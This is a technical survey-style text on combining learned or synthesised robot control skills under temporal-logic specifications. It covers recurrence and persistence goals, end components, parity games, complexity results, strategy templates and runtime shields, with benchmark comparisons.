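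Policies that consider the whole task must handle a number of possible target sequences that grows exponentially with the number of different targets. When Jackermeier and colleagues increased that number in a simulated robot-arm environment, StructLTL's success rate fell sharply beyond nine targets. GenZ-LTL kept its success rate when it used a hand-designed filter that reduces every observation to "things to reach" and "things to avoid". Without the filter, it had lost most of its success by eleven targets. None of the six methods both considered the whole task and performed well with many targets.

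*Composing Learned Robot Behaviors with Temporal Logic at Runtime* (Zoellner, Manganaris et al., 2026) describes robots that learn behaviors from demonstrations and combine them only once they receive an instruction. One neural network proposes several short movements, and another predicts what each will eventually bring about, such as an open drawer or a light that is on. The controller carries out the movement whose predicted outcome brings the task's automaton closest to acceptance, then repeats the process.

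In a two-dimensional navigation test, the networks were trained only on demonstrations of reaching a single region. The controller still completed every run on sequences of up to five regions, with 50 runs per sequence. With 50 successes in 50 runs, the true failure rate could be as high as about 6%, at 95% confidence. In CALVIN, a simulated kitchen-like workspace with a drawer, a sliding door and lights, the average success rate on six composite instructions was 94.3%.

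The CALVIN tests also show why a guarantee about a plan may not hold when a robot carries it out. Two competing methods, LTLDoG and TeLoGraF, generate a sequence of future states and the actions meant to produce them. For single goals such as closing the drawer, the generated states satisfied the goal in every trial. But the robot rarely achieved the goal when it carried out the actions, because the drawer moved in the planned states without any robot movement that would push it.

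Zoellner and colleagues say that their controller does not guarantee satisfaction, because it predicts only the next outcome and chooses greedily. On the one-door floor, visiting the shelf and visiting the dock would each bring the automaton for F *a* ∧ F *b* one step closer to acceptance, so the score would not favour visiting the shelf first. The researchers suggest predicting several outcomes ahead, but the demonstrations would then have to contain longer combinations of behaviours.

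## Combining goals that must recur and conditions that must persist

A single visit to the shelf satisfies F *a*, and the controller can then pursue the next goal. The recurrence property GF *a*, which could describe a patrol, requires the robot to visit the shelf infinitely often. The persistence property FG *c* requires the robot to stay in region *c* from some moment on. A controller can achieve several recurring goals by switching between skills forever, but this switching usually violates a condition that must persist.

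### Alternating on arrival

Suppose the door to the dock now opens from both sides. The skill π_a drives to the shelf and waits there, so it satisfies GF *a*, and π_b does the same for the dock. Neither skill achieves the other's goal, but a controller can achieve both by running π_a until the robot reaches the shelf, then π_b until it reaches the dock, and repeating.

This satisfies GF *a* ∧ GF *b* if the robot starts in a set of states *K* with two properties:

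- Neither skill ever leaves *K*.
- From every state in *K*, π_a satisfies GF *a* and π_b satisfies GF *b*.

The proof is by induction on the phases. In the first phase, π_a has control and the robot starts in *K*, so it reaches the shelf after finitely many steps without leaving *K*, and the phase ends. π_b then takes over in *K* and reaches the dock after finitely many steps, also without leaving *K*. By induction, every phase ends and the next one starts in *K*, so there are infinitely many phases, ending alternately at the shelf and at the dock. The controller checks for arrival only after a move, so each phase takes at least one step and the visits happen at different moments. If a skill has memory, the controller resets that memory at the start of each phase.

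The proof also works for skills that succeed with probability 1. Each phase then fails with probability 0, and because there are countably many phases, the probability that any of them fails is also 0. The proof does not work for skills that succeed with probability 0.99, since the robot has infinitely many opportunities to fail.

The same rule covers any finite number of goals in rotation. It also works without a shared region, as long as π_b succeeds from every state where π_a can hand over, and vice versa. On the original one-door floor, this condition fails at the dock, because a robot that has visited the dock can never return to the shelf. Each skill satisfies its own recurrence property from the hall, but no policy satisfies both.

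### Clocks and memory

Switching between skills at fixed intervals can fail even when switching on arrival at each goal works. Suppose the shelf and the dock are at the ends of a corridor, at positions 0 and 10, and the robot starts at position 5 and moves one position per step. If the controller switches every four steps, π_a takes the robot to position 1 and π_b takes it back to position 5. This cycle repeats forever, so the robot never reaches either end.

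Switching at fixed intervals of ten steps or more would work here, because no journey takes longer than ten steps. But if people can block the corridor for any finite length of time, no fixed interval is always long enough, whereas switching on arrival doesn't require a limit on journey time.

The controller also needs one bit of memory to record the current target. A deterministic memoryless policy always moves the same way from position 5. If it moves left, a robot that has reached position 5 never gets to the dock afterwards, and if it moves right, the robot never gets to the shelf.

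A robot can use randomness instead of the bit. If it chooses left or right with equal probability at every step, it visits both ends infinitely often with probability 1, but it takes 100 steps on average to get from one end to the other. A robot that uses the bit to store its destination takes 10.

### Conditions that must persist

Let *c* be the part of the floor with radio reception and *d* the part that a camera covers. One skill drives the robot to a corner with reception and parks it there, and another parks it in a corner that the camera covers. The skills satisfy FG *c* and FG *d* respectively from anywhere on the floor, and neither leaves the floor, so they meet the conditions that were sufficient for recurring goals. Yet they may not help satisfy FG *c* ∧ FG *d*. If the robot keeps alternating between the two corners, it interrupts both conditions infinitely often.

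The conjunction is equivalent to FG(*c* ∧ *d*), so the robot needs a place inside both regions where it can remain. If the only spot with both reception and camera coverage is on a slope where the robot cannot stop, no policy satisfies the conjunction. The robot needs a controlled invariant set inside the overlap and a skill that is certain to reach it. A second skill can then keep the robot there. Sometimes an existing skill already reaches such a set and stays in it, for example if the corner with reception is also in view of the camera.

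For the disjunction FG *c* ∨ FG *d*, either skill is sufficient, but the controller must eventually commit to one. A robot that keeps moving between the two corners because the other one always looks better satisfies neither condition. If *c* and *d* together cover the whole floor, this robot still satisfies FG(*c* ∨ *d*), which is a weaker requirement than the disjunction. The controller can switch skills any finite number of times, provided the last skill can succeed from where it takes over. Capping the number of switches ensures that the switching stops.

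Recurring goals need no such commitment, since GF *a* ∨ GF *b* is equivalent to GF(*a* ∨ *b*). The robot can switch between the two goals forever, as long as it keeps reaching one or the other.

### Visiting a place while staying in a region

The mixed requirement GF *a* ∧ FG *c* means that the robot must keep visiting the shelf forever and, from some point on, never leave the area with reception. Having a skill for each half may again not help. If the usual route to the shelf passes through a dead zone, the first skill keeps visiting the shelf but also keeps losing reception, while the second stays in the reception area and never visits the shelf.

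The proof of the alternation rule shows that the robot stays inside *K* throughout, which suggests a repair. If *K* lies inside *c*, the robot has reception the whole time. The engineer therefore needs one skill that brings the robot into such a set and another that reaches the shelf from anywhere in the set without leaving it. With a third skill that reaches the dock from anywhere in the set, also without leaving it, the robot can alternate between shelf and dock and satisfy GF *a* ∧ GF *b* ∧ FG *c*.

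A recurring goal can also rule out places where a persistent condition would let the robot settle. *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* includes the task G((green ∨ yellow) → F red) ∧ FG(green ∨ purple) in a world of coloured zones that never overlap. The second part alone would let the robot settle in either green or purple. But every visit to green requires a later visit to red, which is outside both permitted zones. The robot therefore has to settle in purple, and a skill trained to settle in green won't satisfy the task.

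### End components

In an MDP with finitely many states, the concept of an end component covers all these cases. An end component is a set of states *U*, with a choice of allowed actions in each state, such that allowed actions never lead out of *U* and the robot can use them to get from any state in *U* to any other. *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2024) describes it informally as a set in which the system can remain forever.

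*Model and Objective Separation with Conditional Lower Bounds* (2016) states that a robot inside an end component *U* can visit every state in *U* infinitely often with probability 1 and never leave. It can do this by choosing at random among the allowed actions. For any target state in *U*, there are a number of steps *N* and a probability *p* > 0 such that the robot, wherever it starts in *U*, reaches the target within *N* steps with probability at least *p*. The probability of missing the target in *k* successive blocks of *N* steps is at most (1 − *p*)ᵏ, which tends to zero as *k* grows. The robot therefore reaches the target with probability 1, and the same argument applies after each visit.

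Conversely, under any policy, the states that a run visits infinitely often form an end component with probability 1. If the robot takes an action in some state infinitely often, then with probability 1 each possible outcome of that action also occurs infinitely often, so those outcomes belong to the set too. The states are connected because the run keeps returning to all of them. *Probabilistic Systems with LimSup and LimInf Objectives* (2008) uses this fact to reduce questions about infinite runs to questions about finitely many sets.

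The long-run outcome therefore depends on which end component the robot ends up in. A *Büchi condition* requires a run to visit a set of states infinitely often, and a *co-Büchi condition* requires every state that the run visits infinitely often to lie in a given set, as *A PSPACE Algorithm for Almost-Sure Rabin Objectives in Multi-Environment MDPs* (2024) defines them. A generalised Büchi condition lists several sets and requires infinitely many visits to each. A Rabin pair combines a Büchi condition with a co-Büchi condition. *Satisfiability Bounds for ω-Regular Properties in Bounded-Parameter Markov Decision Processes* (2022) defines it by one set that the run may visit only finitely often and another that it must visit infinitely often. Here the first set is everything outside *c*, and the second is *a*.

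| Requirement | Condition | A suitable end component |
|---|---|---|
| GF *a* ∧ GF *b* | Generalised Büchi | Contains a state in *a* and a state in *b* |
| GF *a* ∨ GF *b* | Büchi | Contains a state in *a* or a state in *b* |
| FG *c* ∧ FG *d* | Co-Büchi | Lies inside both *c* and *d* |
| FG *c* ∨ FG *d* | Either of two co-Büchi conditions | Lies inside *c* or lies inside *d* |
| GF *a* ∧ FG *c* | Rabin pair | Lies inside *c* and contains a state in *a* |

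The highest probability of satisfying one of these requirements under any policy equals the highest probability of reaching a suitable end component. On the one-door floor, the dock forms an end component by itself because the robot can wait there, but no end component contains both the dock and the shelf. The highest probability of satisfying GF *a* ∧ GF *b* is therefore 0.

Recurring goals are easier to check because a larger end component contains at least as many goals. Two end components that share a state merge into one, so every state belongs to at most one maximal end component, and an algorithm only has to check the maximal ones. For FG *c*, a larger component is less likely to fit inside *c*, so the algorithm first deletes the states outside *c* and then looks for end components in what remains.

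### How often is infinitely often?

GF *a* places no limit on the time between visits. Suppose a robot delivers crates from the hall to shelves, one per two-minute round trip. If it serves one shelf, that shelf receives a crate every two minutes. If it serves ten shelves in rotation, each receives a crate every 20 minutes. Both schedules satisfy GF for every shelf served. A robot that waits one hour before the next delivery, then two hours, and keeps doubling the wait also satisfies GF, although its long-run delivery rate is zero.

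If each shelf runs empty after 15 minutes, the skill for a single shelf meets the deadline with 13 minutes to spare, but the rotation of ten shelves misses it every time. The robot can serve at most seven shelves, because seven round trips take 14 minutes and eight take 16. "A delivery at least every 15 minutes" is a safety property, because a finite run is enough to detect a missed deadline. To preserve it, the engineer must add up all the trip times in the rotation, just as for the entries to the cold room.

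Giving priority to one shelf means the others receive crates less often. If every second trip goes to an urgent shelf, that shelf receives a crate every four minutes, but each of the other nine receives one only every 36 minutes.

### How learning systems represent endless tasks

Most learning methods for such tasks use an automaton to give the policy memory. For GF *a* ∧ GF *b*, a deterministic Büchi automaton can record whether the shelf or the dock is next, which is the one bit of memory the alternation rule needs. It can also pass through an accepting state each time the robot completes a round.

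No deterministic Büchi automaton can recognise FG *a*. Suppose one did. If the robot stayed at the shelf long enough, the automaton would have to reach an accepting state. The robot could then leave for one step, return, and wait until the automaton reached an accepting state again. Repeating this forever would produce a trace that the automaton accepts but that violates FG *a*, because the robot leaves the shelf infinitely often.

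Limit-deterministic Büchi automata avoid the problem with a jump, a move that the automaton can make without reading a state. For FG *a*, the automaton can stay in its first part for any number of steps before jumping to a second part, which accepts only if *a* holds from then on. The learner treats the jump as an extra action and so chooses when to make it. The automaton rejects a run if the robot leaves the shelf after jumping or never jumps.

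According to Bozkurt, Belta and Lin's *Accelerated Learning with Linear Temporal Logic Using Differentiable Simulation* (2025), Hahn and colleagues introduced these automata to the verification of MDPs in 2015. Sickert and colleagues published a translation from LTL to these automata in 2016, and Hasanbeig and colleagues combined them with Q-learning, a standard reinforcement-learning method, in 2018. A policy that takes both the environment's state and the automaton's state as input needs no other memory to maximize the probability of satisfying the formula.

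The learner also needs a suitable reward. Giving one point for each visit to an accepting state, discounted by a factor γ per step, can make the learner prefer actions that are less likely to satisfy the formula, because this reward favours frequent visits and the formula only requires that visits never stop. *DeepLTL* (Jackermeier and Abate, 2024) gives an example adapted from Voloshin and colleagues. One action leads with certainty to a loop that accepts every second step. The other leads with probability 0.99 to a loop that accepts at every step, and otherwise to a dead end. The expected returns are 1/(1 − γ²) and 0.99/(1 − γ), so the learner prefers the riskier action whenever γ exceeds about 0.01. At γ = 0.99, the returns are about 50 and 99.

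Eventual discounting, which Voloshin and colleagues proposed in 2023, discounts only at visits to accepting states, not at the steps between them. Both loops then have the same value, so the certain action has the higher expected return. Bozkurt and colleagues use another state-dependent discount, under which the expected return approaches the probability of satisfying the formula as the discount factor tends to 1. Jackermeier and Abate still train DeepLTL with ordinary discounting because they also want the robot to be quick, and they accept that the result may not have the highest probability of success.

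### Measured results

For an endless task, DeepLTL's sequence of targets follows a cycle through an accepting state of the automaton, repeated a fixed number of times to keep the sequence finite. In ZoneEnv, DeepLTL completed an average of 4.16 rounds per episode when it had to keep visiting blue and green, compared with 3.14 for GCRL-LTL. With yellow as a third goal and magenta forbidden, DeepLTL's average fell to 1.71 and GCRL-LTL's to 1.31. A third goal at similar distances would by itself reduce 4.16 rounds to about 2.8, so the forbidden zone or other difficulties probably account for the rest of the drop.

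On FG blue, DeepLTL stayed in the blue zone for an average of 563 steps after committing to it, while GCRL-LTL averaged 266. The comparison is not quite even because GCRL-LTL has no jump action, so its count started when the robot first entered the zone, even if it was only passing through.

*Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* compared newer methods over 1,000 steps in ZoneEnv-NM. The first row of the table gives the number of completed rounds, and the other rows give the number of steps the robot stayed in the required zone.

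| Task | DeepLTL | GenZ-LTL | StructLTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GF red ∧ GF green ∧ GF yellow | 2.16 | 4.44 | 3.08 |
| FG red | 563 | 412 | 646 |
| FG red ∧ F(yellow ∧ F green) | 356 | 333 | 465 |
| G((green ∨ yellow) → F red) ∧ FG(green ∨ purple) | 528 | 374 | 672 |

GenZ-LTL, which pursues one target at a time, did best on the recurring goals. This fits the alternation rule, which says that a robot doesn't need to plan ahead if it can travel freely between its goals. But most of GenZ-LTL's lead comes from the hand-designed filter on its observations. Without the filter, it completed only 1.96 rounds and stayed in red for just 43 steps.

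StructLTL did best on all three persistence tasks. In training, it and DeepLTL never had to stay in a zone for more than 60 steps, but both learned to stay much longer. In a separate warehouse environment, StructLTL stayed in region A for an average of 881 steps when that was the whole task, and for 683 when it also had to be carrying a crate. It received both conditions as a single goal, so it did not have to combine separate skills for staying and carrying.

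*Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* (Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi, 2025) uses deterministic Büchi automata, so its method, ACQL, covers recurrence but not FG. ACQL trains one network to predict reward and another to predict the lowest level of safety the robot will reach. The robot then picks the action with the highest predicted reward among those predicted to be safe. The researchers prove that ACQL converges to an optimal policy when there are finitely many states and actions, but their experiments use continuous simulations.

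In one task, the robot had to travel back and forth between two goals forever without entering a forbidden region. ACQL succeeded in 62.5% of runs with a simulated point mass, 82.5% with a quadcopter and 77.5% with a four-legged robot, while two older methods never succeeded. One of these, the Logical Options Framework, trains a separate skill for each goal. It completed a plain sequence of two goals in at least 91% of runs, but failed in most runs when it had to reach a single goal and avoid the forbidden region. It is therefore more likely that it failed the back-and-forth task because its penalties did not train the skills to avoid the region than because it had to alternate between goals.

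### What a finite test can establish

A run counted as a success in that experiment if the robot stayed safe and completed at least one full loop in 1,000 steps. Manganaris and colleagues chose this criterion because a finite run cannot meaningfully measure success on an endless task. A test can show that a robot violated the safety part of a task, but it cannot show whether the robot satisfies the recurring part, because no finite prefix of a run determines whether a property such as GF *a* holds.

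Small failure rates are especially easy to miss in short tests. Suppose a robot has a 0.1% chance of getting permanently stuck in each round. In a test with four rounds per run, about 99.6% of runs would succeed. After 1,000 rounds, the robot would have only about a 37% chance of still moving, and with probability 1 it would eventually get stuck.

Averages for persistence are also ambiguous. If robots spend an average of 646 of 1,000 steps in the red zone, they may all have arrived late and stayed, or some may have arrived early and left. Only robots that stayed could still satisfy FG red without returning.

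In a deterministic system with finitely many states, a finite run can prove that goals will keep recurring. Once the robot and its controller, including the controller's memory, return to an earlier combined state, everything since then will repeat forever. If the robot visited both the shelf and the dock in that time, GF *a* ∧ GF *b* holds from the run's starting state. Real robots have continuous states and random disturbances, so they almost never return to exactly the same state.

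For these systems, two claims about finite behaviour are enough to establish that alternation works with probability 1: no step of either skill leaves *K*, and from every state in *K*, each skill reaches its goal within some fixed number of steps *N* with at least some fixed probability *p* > 0. The argument about successive blocks of *N* steps then guarantees infinitely many visits to each goal. Even a 10% chance of reaching the goal within 1,000 steps is sufficient. Staying in *K* has to be guaranteed exactly, because a robot with even a tiny chance of leaving at every step is certain to leave eventually. Tests can estimate both properties from sampled states, but only a proof can establish them for all of *K*.

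## Combining strategies against an adversarial environment

In an MDP, everything the robot does not control is random. But some guarantees must hold in the worst case, for example when the robot shares the floor with people whose actions nobody can predict. Researchers model these cases as a game in which the controller plays against the environment. Combining guarantees is harder in such a game because the environment can respond to what the robot has already done.

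### Winning regions

The game takes place on a finite graph of states. Each state belongs to either the controller or the environment, and its owner chooses the next state. A strategy is a rule that determines one player's choices from the history so far. The controller's strategy is winning from a state if every possible trace from that state under the strategy satisfies the objective φ. The winning region of φ, written W(φ), is the set of states from which the controller has a winning strategy. An MDP becomes such a game if the environment, not chance, picks the outcome of each action.

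On the two-door floor, the robot could reach the shelf or the dock but never both. Suppose a colleague operates a gate added between the shelf and the dock. The colleague may keep the gate shut forever, so the hall is in W(F *a*) and in W(F *b*), but not in W(F *a* ∧ F *b*). If the gate instead opened at random half the time, the robot could drive to the shelf, keep trying the gate and reach the dock with probability 1.

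A combination with "or" can be possible even when neither part is, as with the lift that led to either the meat store or the bakery. The same can happen with goals. Suppose the colleague stands at a junction and chooses whether to send the robot to the shelf or the dock, and the robot has to stay where it is sent. The controller can force neither F *a* nor F *b*, but the junction is in W(F *a* ∨ F *b*).

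In general, two inclusions hold, and these examples show that both can be strict:

- W(φ₁ ∧ φ₂) ⊆ W(φ₁) ∩ W(φ₂)
- W(φ₁) ∪ W(φ₂) ⊆ W(φ₁ ∨ φ₂)

The two failures are duals, because for every LTL objective exactly one of the players has a winning strategy from each state. In the gate example, the environment cannot force the robot to miss the shelf and cannot force it to miss the dock, but it can force the robot to miss at least one.

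For conjunction, both sides are equal when only the environment has choices. The controller then has just one strategy, and if that strategy satisfies each of two properties, it satisfies their conjunction, as with a single policy. For disjunction, both sides are equal when only the controller has choices, because it then picks the whole trace, and a trace that satisfies a disjunction satisfies at least one of the disjuncts.

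### The cost of several goals

For a single goal, the winning region can be computed in time proportional to the size of the graph. The algorithm starts with the goal states. It then adds each controller state that has a move into the current set, and each environment state whose moves all lead into it, until there are no more to add. The result is the goal's attractor. The controller needs no memory, because it can always move one step closer to the goal.

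In *Generalised Reachability Games*, Bose, Fijalkow and colleagues (2026) study games in which the controller must reach several targets in any order. Each target is a set of places, and the controller reaches it by visiting any one of them. The controller can win only if the starting state lies in every target's attractor, but this is not sufficient, as the hall in the gate example shows.

If each target is a single place, the controller can win only if, for every two attractors, one contains the other, which is fast to check. Suppose neither of two attractors contains the other. Then the controller cannot force a visit to either place from the other. If it could, it could run the two strategies in sequence, and one attractor would contain the other. The environment can therefore wait until the robot reaches one of the places and then keep it away from the other forever, so the controller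 cannot win from any state.

If the attractors are nested, the controller wins from every state in the smallest one by visiting the targets in a fixed order, from smallest attractor to largest, whatever the environment does. On the original one-door floor, the shelf's attractor doesn't include the dock, while the dock's attractor contains the whole floor, so the robot visits the shelf first.

A fixed order may not be enough when a target consists of several places. In the earlier lift example, each floor had its own shelf and dock, and the right order depended on the floor. Bose and colleagues prove that deciding whether the controller can win is PSPACE-complete in general. It is therefore among the hardest problems solvable with polynomial memory, and all known algorithms for such problems take exponential time in the worst case.

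Fijalkow and Horn (2010), in *The surprising complexity of generalized reachability games*, had already proved this by turning logical formulas into games. One of their examples is

∀*x* ∃*y* ∀*z* (*x* ∨ ¬*y*) ∧ (¬*y* ∨ *z*).

The robot passes three junctions, one for each variable, and at each it goes through either a "true" room or a "false" room. The environment chooses at the junctions for the "for all" variables, *x* and *z*, and the controller chooses at the junction for the "there exists" variable, *y*. Each bracket becomes a target: the first consists of the "true" room for *x* and the "false" room for *y*, and the second consists of the "false" room for *y* and the "true" room for *z*. The controller can reach every target exactly when the formula is true. Here it wins by choosing the "false" room for *y*, which belongs to both targets.

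The problem stays PSPACE-complete even if every target has only three places and the robot can never return to a place it has left. Whether it is easier with at most two places per target is an open question. The difficulty comes from the number of targets with more than one place. Bose and colleagues give an algorithm whose running time is proportional to *m* · *n* · 2ᵏ, where *m* is the number of moves in the graph, *n* the number of single-place targets and *k* the number of larger ones, so the problem is manageable when *k* is small.

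The controller may also need a lot of memory. Fijalkow and Horn describe a game with a central hub and *k* goals. In each round, the environment names a goal *i*. The controller can either visit *i* and return to the hub, or visit every goal except *i*, after which it cannot return. If it has not visited *i* before, it must choose the first option, because the second would miss *i* for good. But it cannot choose the first option every time, because the environment might name the same goal forever. It wins by remembering which goals it has visited and taking the second option as soon as the environment names one of them.

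The controller therefore has to remember which goals the robot has visited. With k goals, there are 2ᵏ possible sets of visited goals, but the controller needs no memory state for the complete set because it has already won by then. That leaves 2ᵏ − 1 states. Fijalkow and Horn prove that this many are always enough and that this game requires all of them. With ten goals, the controller needs 1,023 states, but it needs at most ten if each goal is a single place.

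The player who must prevent the robot from reaching all *k* targets needs fewer states, at most the number of ways to choose ⌊*k*/2⌋ items from *k*. This limit is 252 for ten targets and 2 for two targets, as in the example of the robot that could visit the meat store or the bakery but not both.

### Forcing goals without being able to name them

When the controller cannot reach all the targets, it may try to reach as many as possible. Bose and colleagues give an example with five targets, *v* and *u*₁ to *u*₄, each a single place. At the start, the controller can go to *v*, after which it can reach no other target, or to a state *u*. Every path from *u* passes through at least two targets, but the environment chooses which ones.

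The controller can therefore force visits to at least two targets, but *v* is the only specific target it can guarantee in advance. Going to *u* does not guarantee a visit to any particular one of the others.

This is the same effect as at the colleague's junction. "At least two of the five targets" is a disjunction of ten conjunctions, one for each pair. The controller can guarantee the disjunction but no single conjunction. This matters if another skill takes over afterwards, because a robot that is only guaranteed to have visited some two shelves may not have the parcel that the next skill has to deliver.

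When targets are single places, a polynomial-time algorithm can find the largest set that the controller can promise, but maximising the number it can force is coNP-hard, so that problem is unlikely to have a polynomial-time algorithm.

### Parity objectives

Recurring and persistent requirements need a more general objective. A parity condition assigns each state a whole number, its priority, and a trace satisfies the condition if the highest priority that occurs infinitely often is even. For GF *a*, the shelf has priority 2 and every other state has 1. For FG *c*, the states in *c* have priority 0 and all others have 1. Any LTL formula can be written as a parity condition if the state also includes the current state of a suitable automaton.

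*Window Parity Games* (2016) notes that neither player needs memory in a game with a single parity condition, and that it is a long-standing open question whether a polynomial-time algorithm exists for such games. The problem of deciding the winner is in both NP (every "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check quickly) and coNP (every "no" answer has such a proof).

In *Generalized Parity Games* (2007), Chatterjee, Henzinger and Piterman proved that deciding whether the controller can win is NP-complete for a disjunction of parity conditions and coNP-complete for a conjunction, even with only two conditions. Their proof starts from the satisfiability problem, which asks whether some choice of true and false for the variables *x*₀, *x*₁, … makes every clause in a list true, where a clause is a disjunction such as *x*₁ ∨ ¬*x*₂.

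In each round of the corresponding game, the environment picks a clause, and the controller picks a variable or negated variable from it. Picking *x*ₖ gives priority 2*k* under the first parity condition and 2*k* + 1 under the second. Picking ¬*x*ₖ swaps these priorities. The controller has to satisfy at least one of the conditions.

If some choice of truth values satisfies the formula, the controller always picks a literal that is true under that choice, so it never picks both *x*ₖ and ¬*x*ₖ. Consider the highest-index variable that it picks infinitely often. The controller picks this variable either always unnegated or always negated, so the highest recurring priority is even under one of the two conditions, and the controller wins.

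If no satisfying choice exists, every memoryless strategy picks some *x*ₖ in one clause and ¬*x*ₖ in another. The environment then alternates between those two clauses, so the highest recurring priority under both conditions is the odd number 2*k* + 1. Memory would not help, because a controller never needs it to win a disjunction of parity conditions. The result for conjunctions follows by exchanging the players, since the environment wins exactly when both conditions fail.

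*Synthesizing Permissive Winning Strategy Templates for Parity Games* (Anand, Nayak and Schmuck, 2023) cites the result for conjunctions as NP-completeness, but the original theorem gives coNP-completeness, as do *Partial Solvers for Generalized Parity Games* (2019) and *Algorithm and Strategy Construction for Sure-Almost-Sure Stochastic Parity Games* (2026). The two classes differ in which answer has a short proof. For a disjunction, a memoryless strategy for the controller proves that a guarantee is possible, whereas for a conjunction, a memoryless strategy for the environment proves that it is impossible. A controller that can win a conjunction may need exponential memory to do so.

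Parity conditions are closed under "and", because a suitable automaton can turn any conjunction of them into a single parity condition. According to *Algorithm and Strategy Construction for Sure-Almost-Sure Stochastic Parity Games*, this translation unavoidably causes exponential growth in the worst case. Closure therefore does not make the combined game easy to solve.

Chatterjee and colleagues also identify easier cases. Handling any number of recurring goals takes only polynomial time, as does handling any number of persistent conditions. Recurring goals are easier to combine than goals the robot must reach only once, because the controller can keep rotating between the recurring goals within the winning region.

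| Requirement | Deciding whether the controller can win | Memory the controller may need |
|---|---|---|
| One goal, F *a* | Polynomial | None |
| All of *k* goals, F *a*₁ ∧ … ∧ F *a*ₖ | PSPACE-complete | 2ᵏ − 1 states |
| One of *k* goals, F *a*₁ ∨ … ∨ F *a*ₖ | Polynomial | None |
| Avoid all of *k* hazards | Polynomial | None |
| Avoid at least one of *k* hazards | PSPACE-complete | As many states as there are ways to choose ⌊*k*/2⌋ of *k* |
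| All of *k* recurring goals | Polynomial | One state for each goal |
| One parity condition | In NP and coNP | None |
| All of several parity conditions | coNP-complete | Exponentially many states |
| One of several parity conditions | NP-complete | None |

### When a disjunction needs no memory

An objective is positional if the controller can win without memory on every graph where it can win at all. "Never visit the meat store" and "never visit the bakery" are both positional, but their disjunction is not, because the robot has to remember which of the two it has visited. The past matters here because a finite number of initial steps can decide whether the objective is still achievable.

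An objective is prefix-independent if adding or removing a finite beginning never changes whether a trace satisfies it. GF *a*, FG *c* and all parity conditions have this property. Eryk Kopczyński conjectured in 2006 that the disjunction of prefix-independent positional objectives is always positional. *Positionality in Σ₀² and a completeness result* (2023) recounts that he had found two classes of positional objectives, concave and monotone, each closed under disjunction.

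The conjecture stood for more than 15 years, until *Energy Games over Totally Ordered Groups* (2022) refuted it for finite graphs. Its counterexample generalises games in which each move charges or drains a battery, replacing the number on each move with an element of an ordered algebraic group. The paper constructs two such objectives for which neither player needs memory, but the controller needs memory for their disjunction.

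This did not settle the version for infinite graphs, which requires both objectives to be positional on infinite graphs. *Positional ω-regular languages* (2024) calls that version one of the driving open questions in the field. It lists several classes of objectives for which the conjecture is known to hold, including objectives that depend only on what occurs infinitely often and countable unions of closed sets (the persistence properties of the Manna–Pnueli hierarchy). *Characterising memory in infinite games* (2022) extends the result for persistence properties to strategies with a fixed amount of memory. *Infinite lexicographic products of positional objectives* (2025) proves another special case and describes the general case as open.

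### Strategy templates

Two winning strategies are difficult to combine because each prescribes one move at every point, and they may prescribe different ones. An action filter leaves more freedom, but a filter that only forbids moves cannot ensure progress. The strategy templates of Anand and colleagues add conditions about the long run. A template contains three kinds of constraint:

- The controller must never take an *unsafe edge*, where an edge is a move from one state to another.
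- It may take a *co-live edge* only finitely often.
- A *live group* is a set of edges. If the robot visits any of the states where these edges begin infinitely often, the controller must take edges from the group infinitely often.

Suppose the robot can wait in the hall or drive from there to the shelf, the dock, a charging bay or the spill, and that it returns to the hall from each of them. Three requirements then give three constraints:

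| Requirement | Constraint |
|---|---|
| G ¬*h*: never enter the spill | Hall → spill is unsafe |
| GF(*a* ∨ *b*): keep visiting the shelf or the dock | Hall → shelf and hall → dock form a live group |
| FG ¬*b*: eventually stop visiting the dock | Hall → dock is co-live |

The algorithm combines templates by collecting all their constraints. It can then extract a strategy by deleting the unsafe and co-live edges and taking the remaining edges in turn at each state. In the hall, the robot can then wait, go to the shelf or go to the charging bay. It visits the shelf infinitely often and never enters the spill or the dock, so it satisfies all three requirements.

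This method works if the combined template has no conflicts. A state has a conflict if all its outgoing edges are unsafe or co-live, or if a live group has edges there but all of them are unsafe or co-live. For example, if the second requirement were GF *b*, the live group would contain only the edge from the hall to the dock, which is also co-live. The fork where two safety filters left no permitted action is also a conflict.

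A template for a single parity condition never has conflicts, but a combination may. The algorithm resolves them as follows:

1. Compute a winning region and a template for each requirement separately.
2. Intersect the winning regions and collect the constraints of all the templates.
3. Look for states with conflicts. If there are none, return the region and the combined template.
4. Otherwise, add to every requirement that the robot must eventually stop visiting the conflicting states. This only means giving those states the highest odd priority.
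5. Solve the requirements again within the intersection and repeat from step 2.

Anand and colleagues prove that the method is sound, meaning that every strategy that follows the final template satisfies the conjunction from every state in the returned region. But it is not complete, so it may miss states from which the controller could win.

This happens because a template does not capture every winning strategy. Suppose the robot must "keep visiting the dock, or eventually stay in the hall for good" and also "eventually stop visiting the dock". It can satisfy both requirements by waiting in the hall forever. But the algorithm's template for the first requirement puts the edge from the hall to the dock in a live group, and its template for the second makes the same edge co-live. Together, the templates require the robot to eventually stop visiting the hall. Every other place leads back to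 the hall, so the algorithm returns an empty region, although the controller can win from everywhere. Anand and colleagues give an example with the same structure.

In exchange, the running time with templates grows much more slowly. The exponent in the time bound depends only on the largest number of priorities in any one requirement, rather than on the total across all requirements, as it does for a complete method.

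The researchers compared their tool, PeSTel, with GenZiel, the complete algorithm of Chatterjee and colleagues, on games from a competition for tools that construct controllers. They split an existing objective into several parity conditions in about 200 games and added randomly generated parity conditions in more than 1,400.

| Test | Mean time, PeSTel | Mean time, GenZiel | Games in which PeSTel was faster |
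|---|---|---|---|
| Split objectives, all at once | 343 ms | 64 ms | 74% |
| Random objectives, all at once | 60 ms | 47 ms | 93% |
| Random objectives, one at a time | 91 ms | 208 ms | 97% |

When given all the requirements at once, PeSTel was faster than GenZiel in most games but slower on average. Its hardest games were those with an empty winning region, which GenZiel detects quickly. When requirements arrived one at a time, PeSTel could reuse its earlier templates, while GenZiel had to start again.

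Anand and colleagues report that PeSTel found the complete winning region in all the benchmarks, although their results list one timeout when all the random objectives were given at once and two when they were given one at a time. These results suggest that incompleteness is rare in such games, but most of the added requirements were random, so the tests do not show how often it would occur with requirements that engineers write for the same robot.

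Templates can also help when a robot loses an action, for example because a motor fails. The algorithm marks the lost edges as unsafe and recomputes the template only if this creates a conflict. In tests on more than 200 games, most had no conflict even when 30% of the edges failed.

### Enforcing progress on learned policies

*Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) uses templates to build shields for policies that are already trained. Most earlier shields of this kind only prevented unsafe actions. A STAR, short for "strategy-template-based adaptive runtime shield", also makes a policy achieve recurring goals, while changing its other choices as little as possible.

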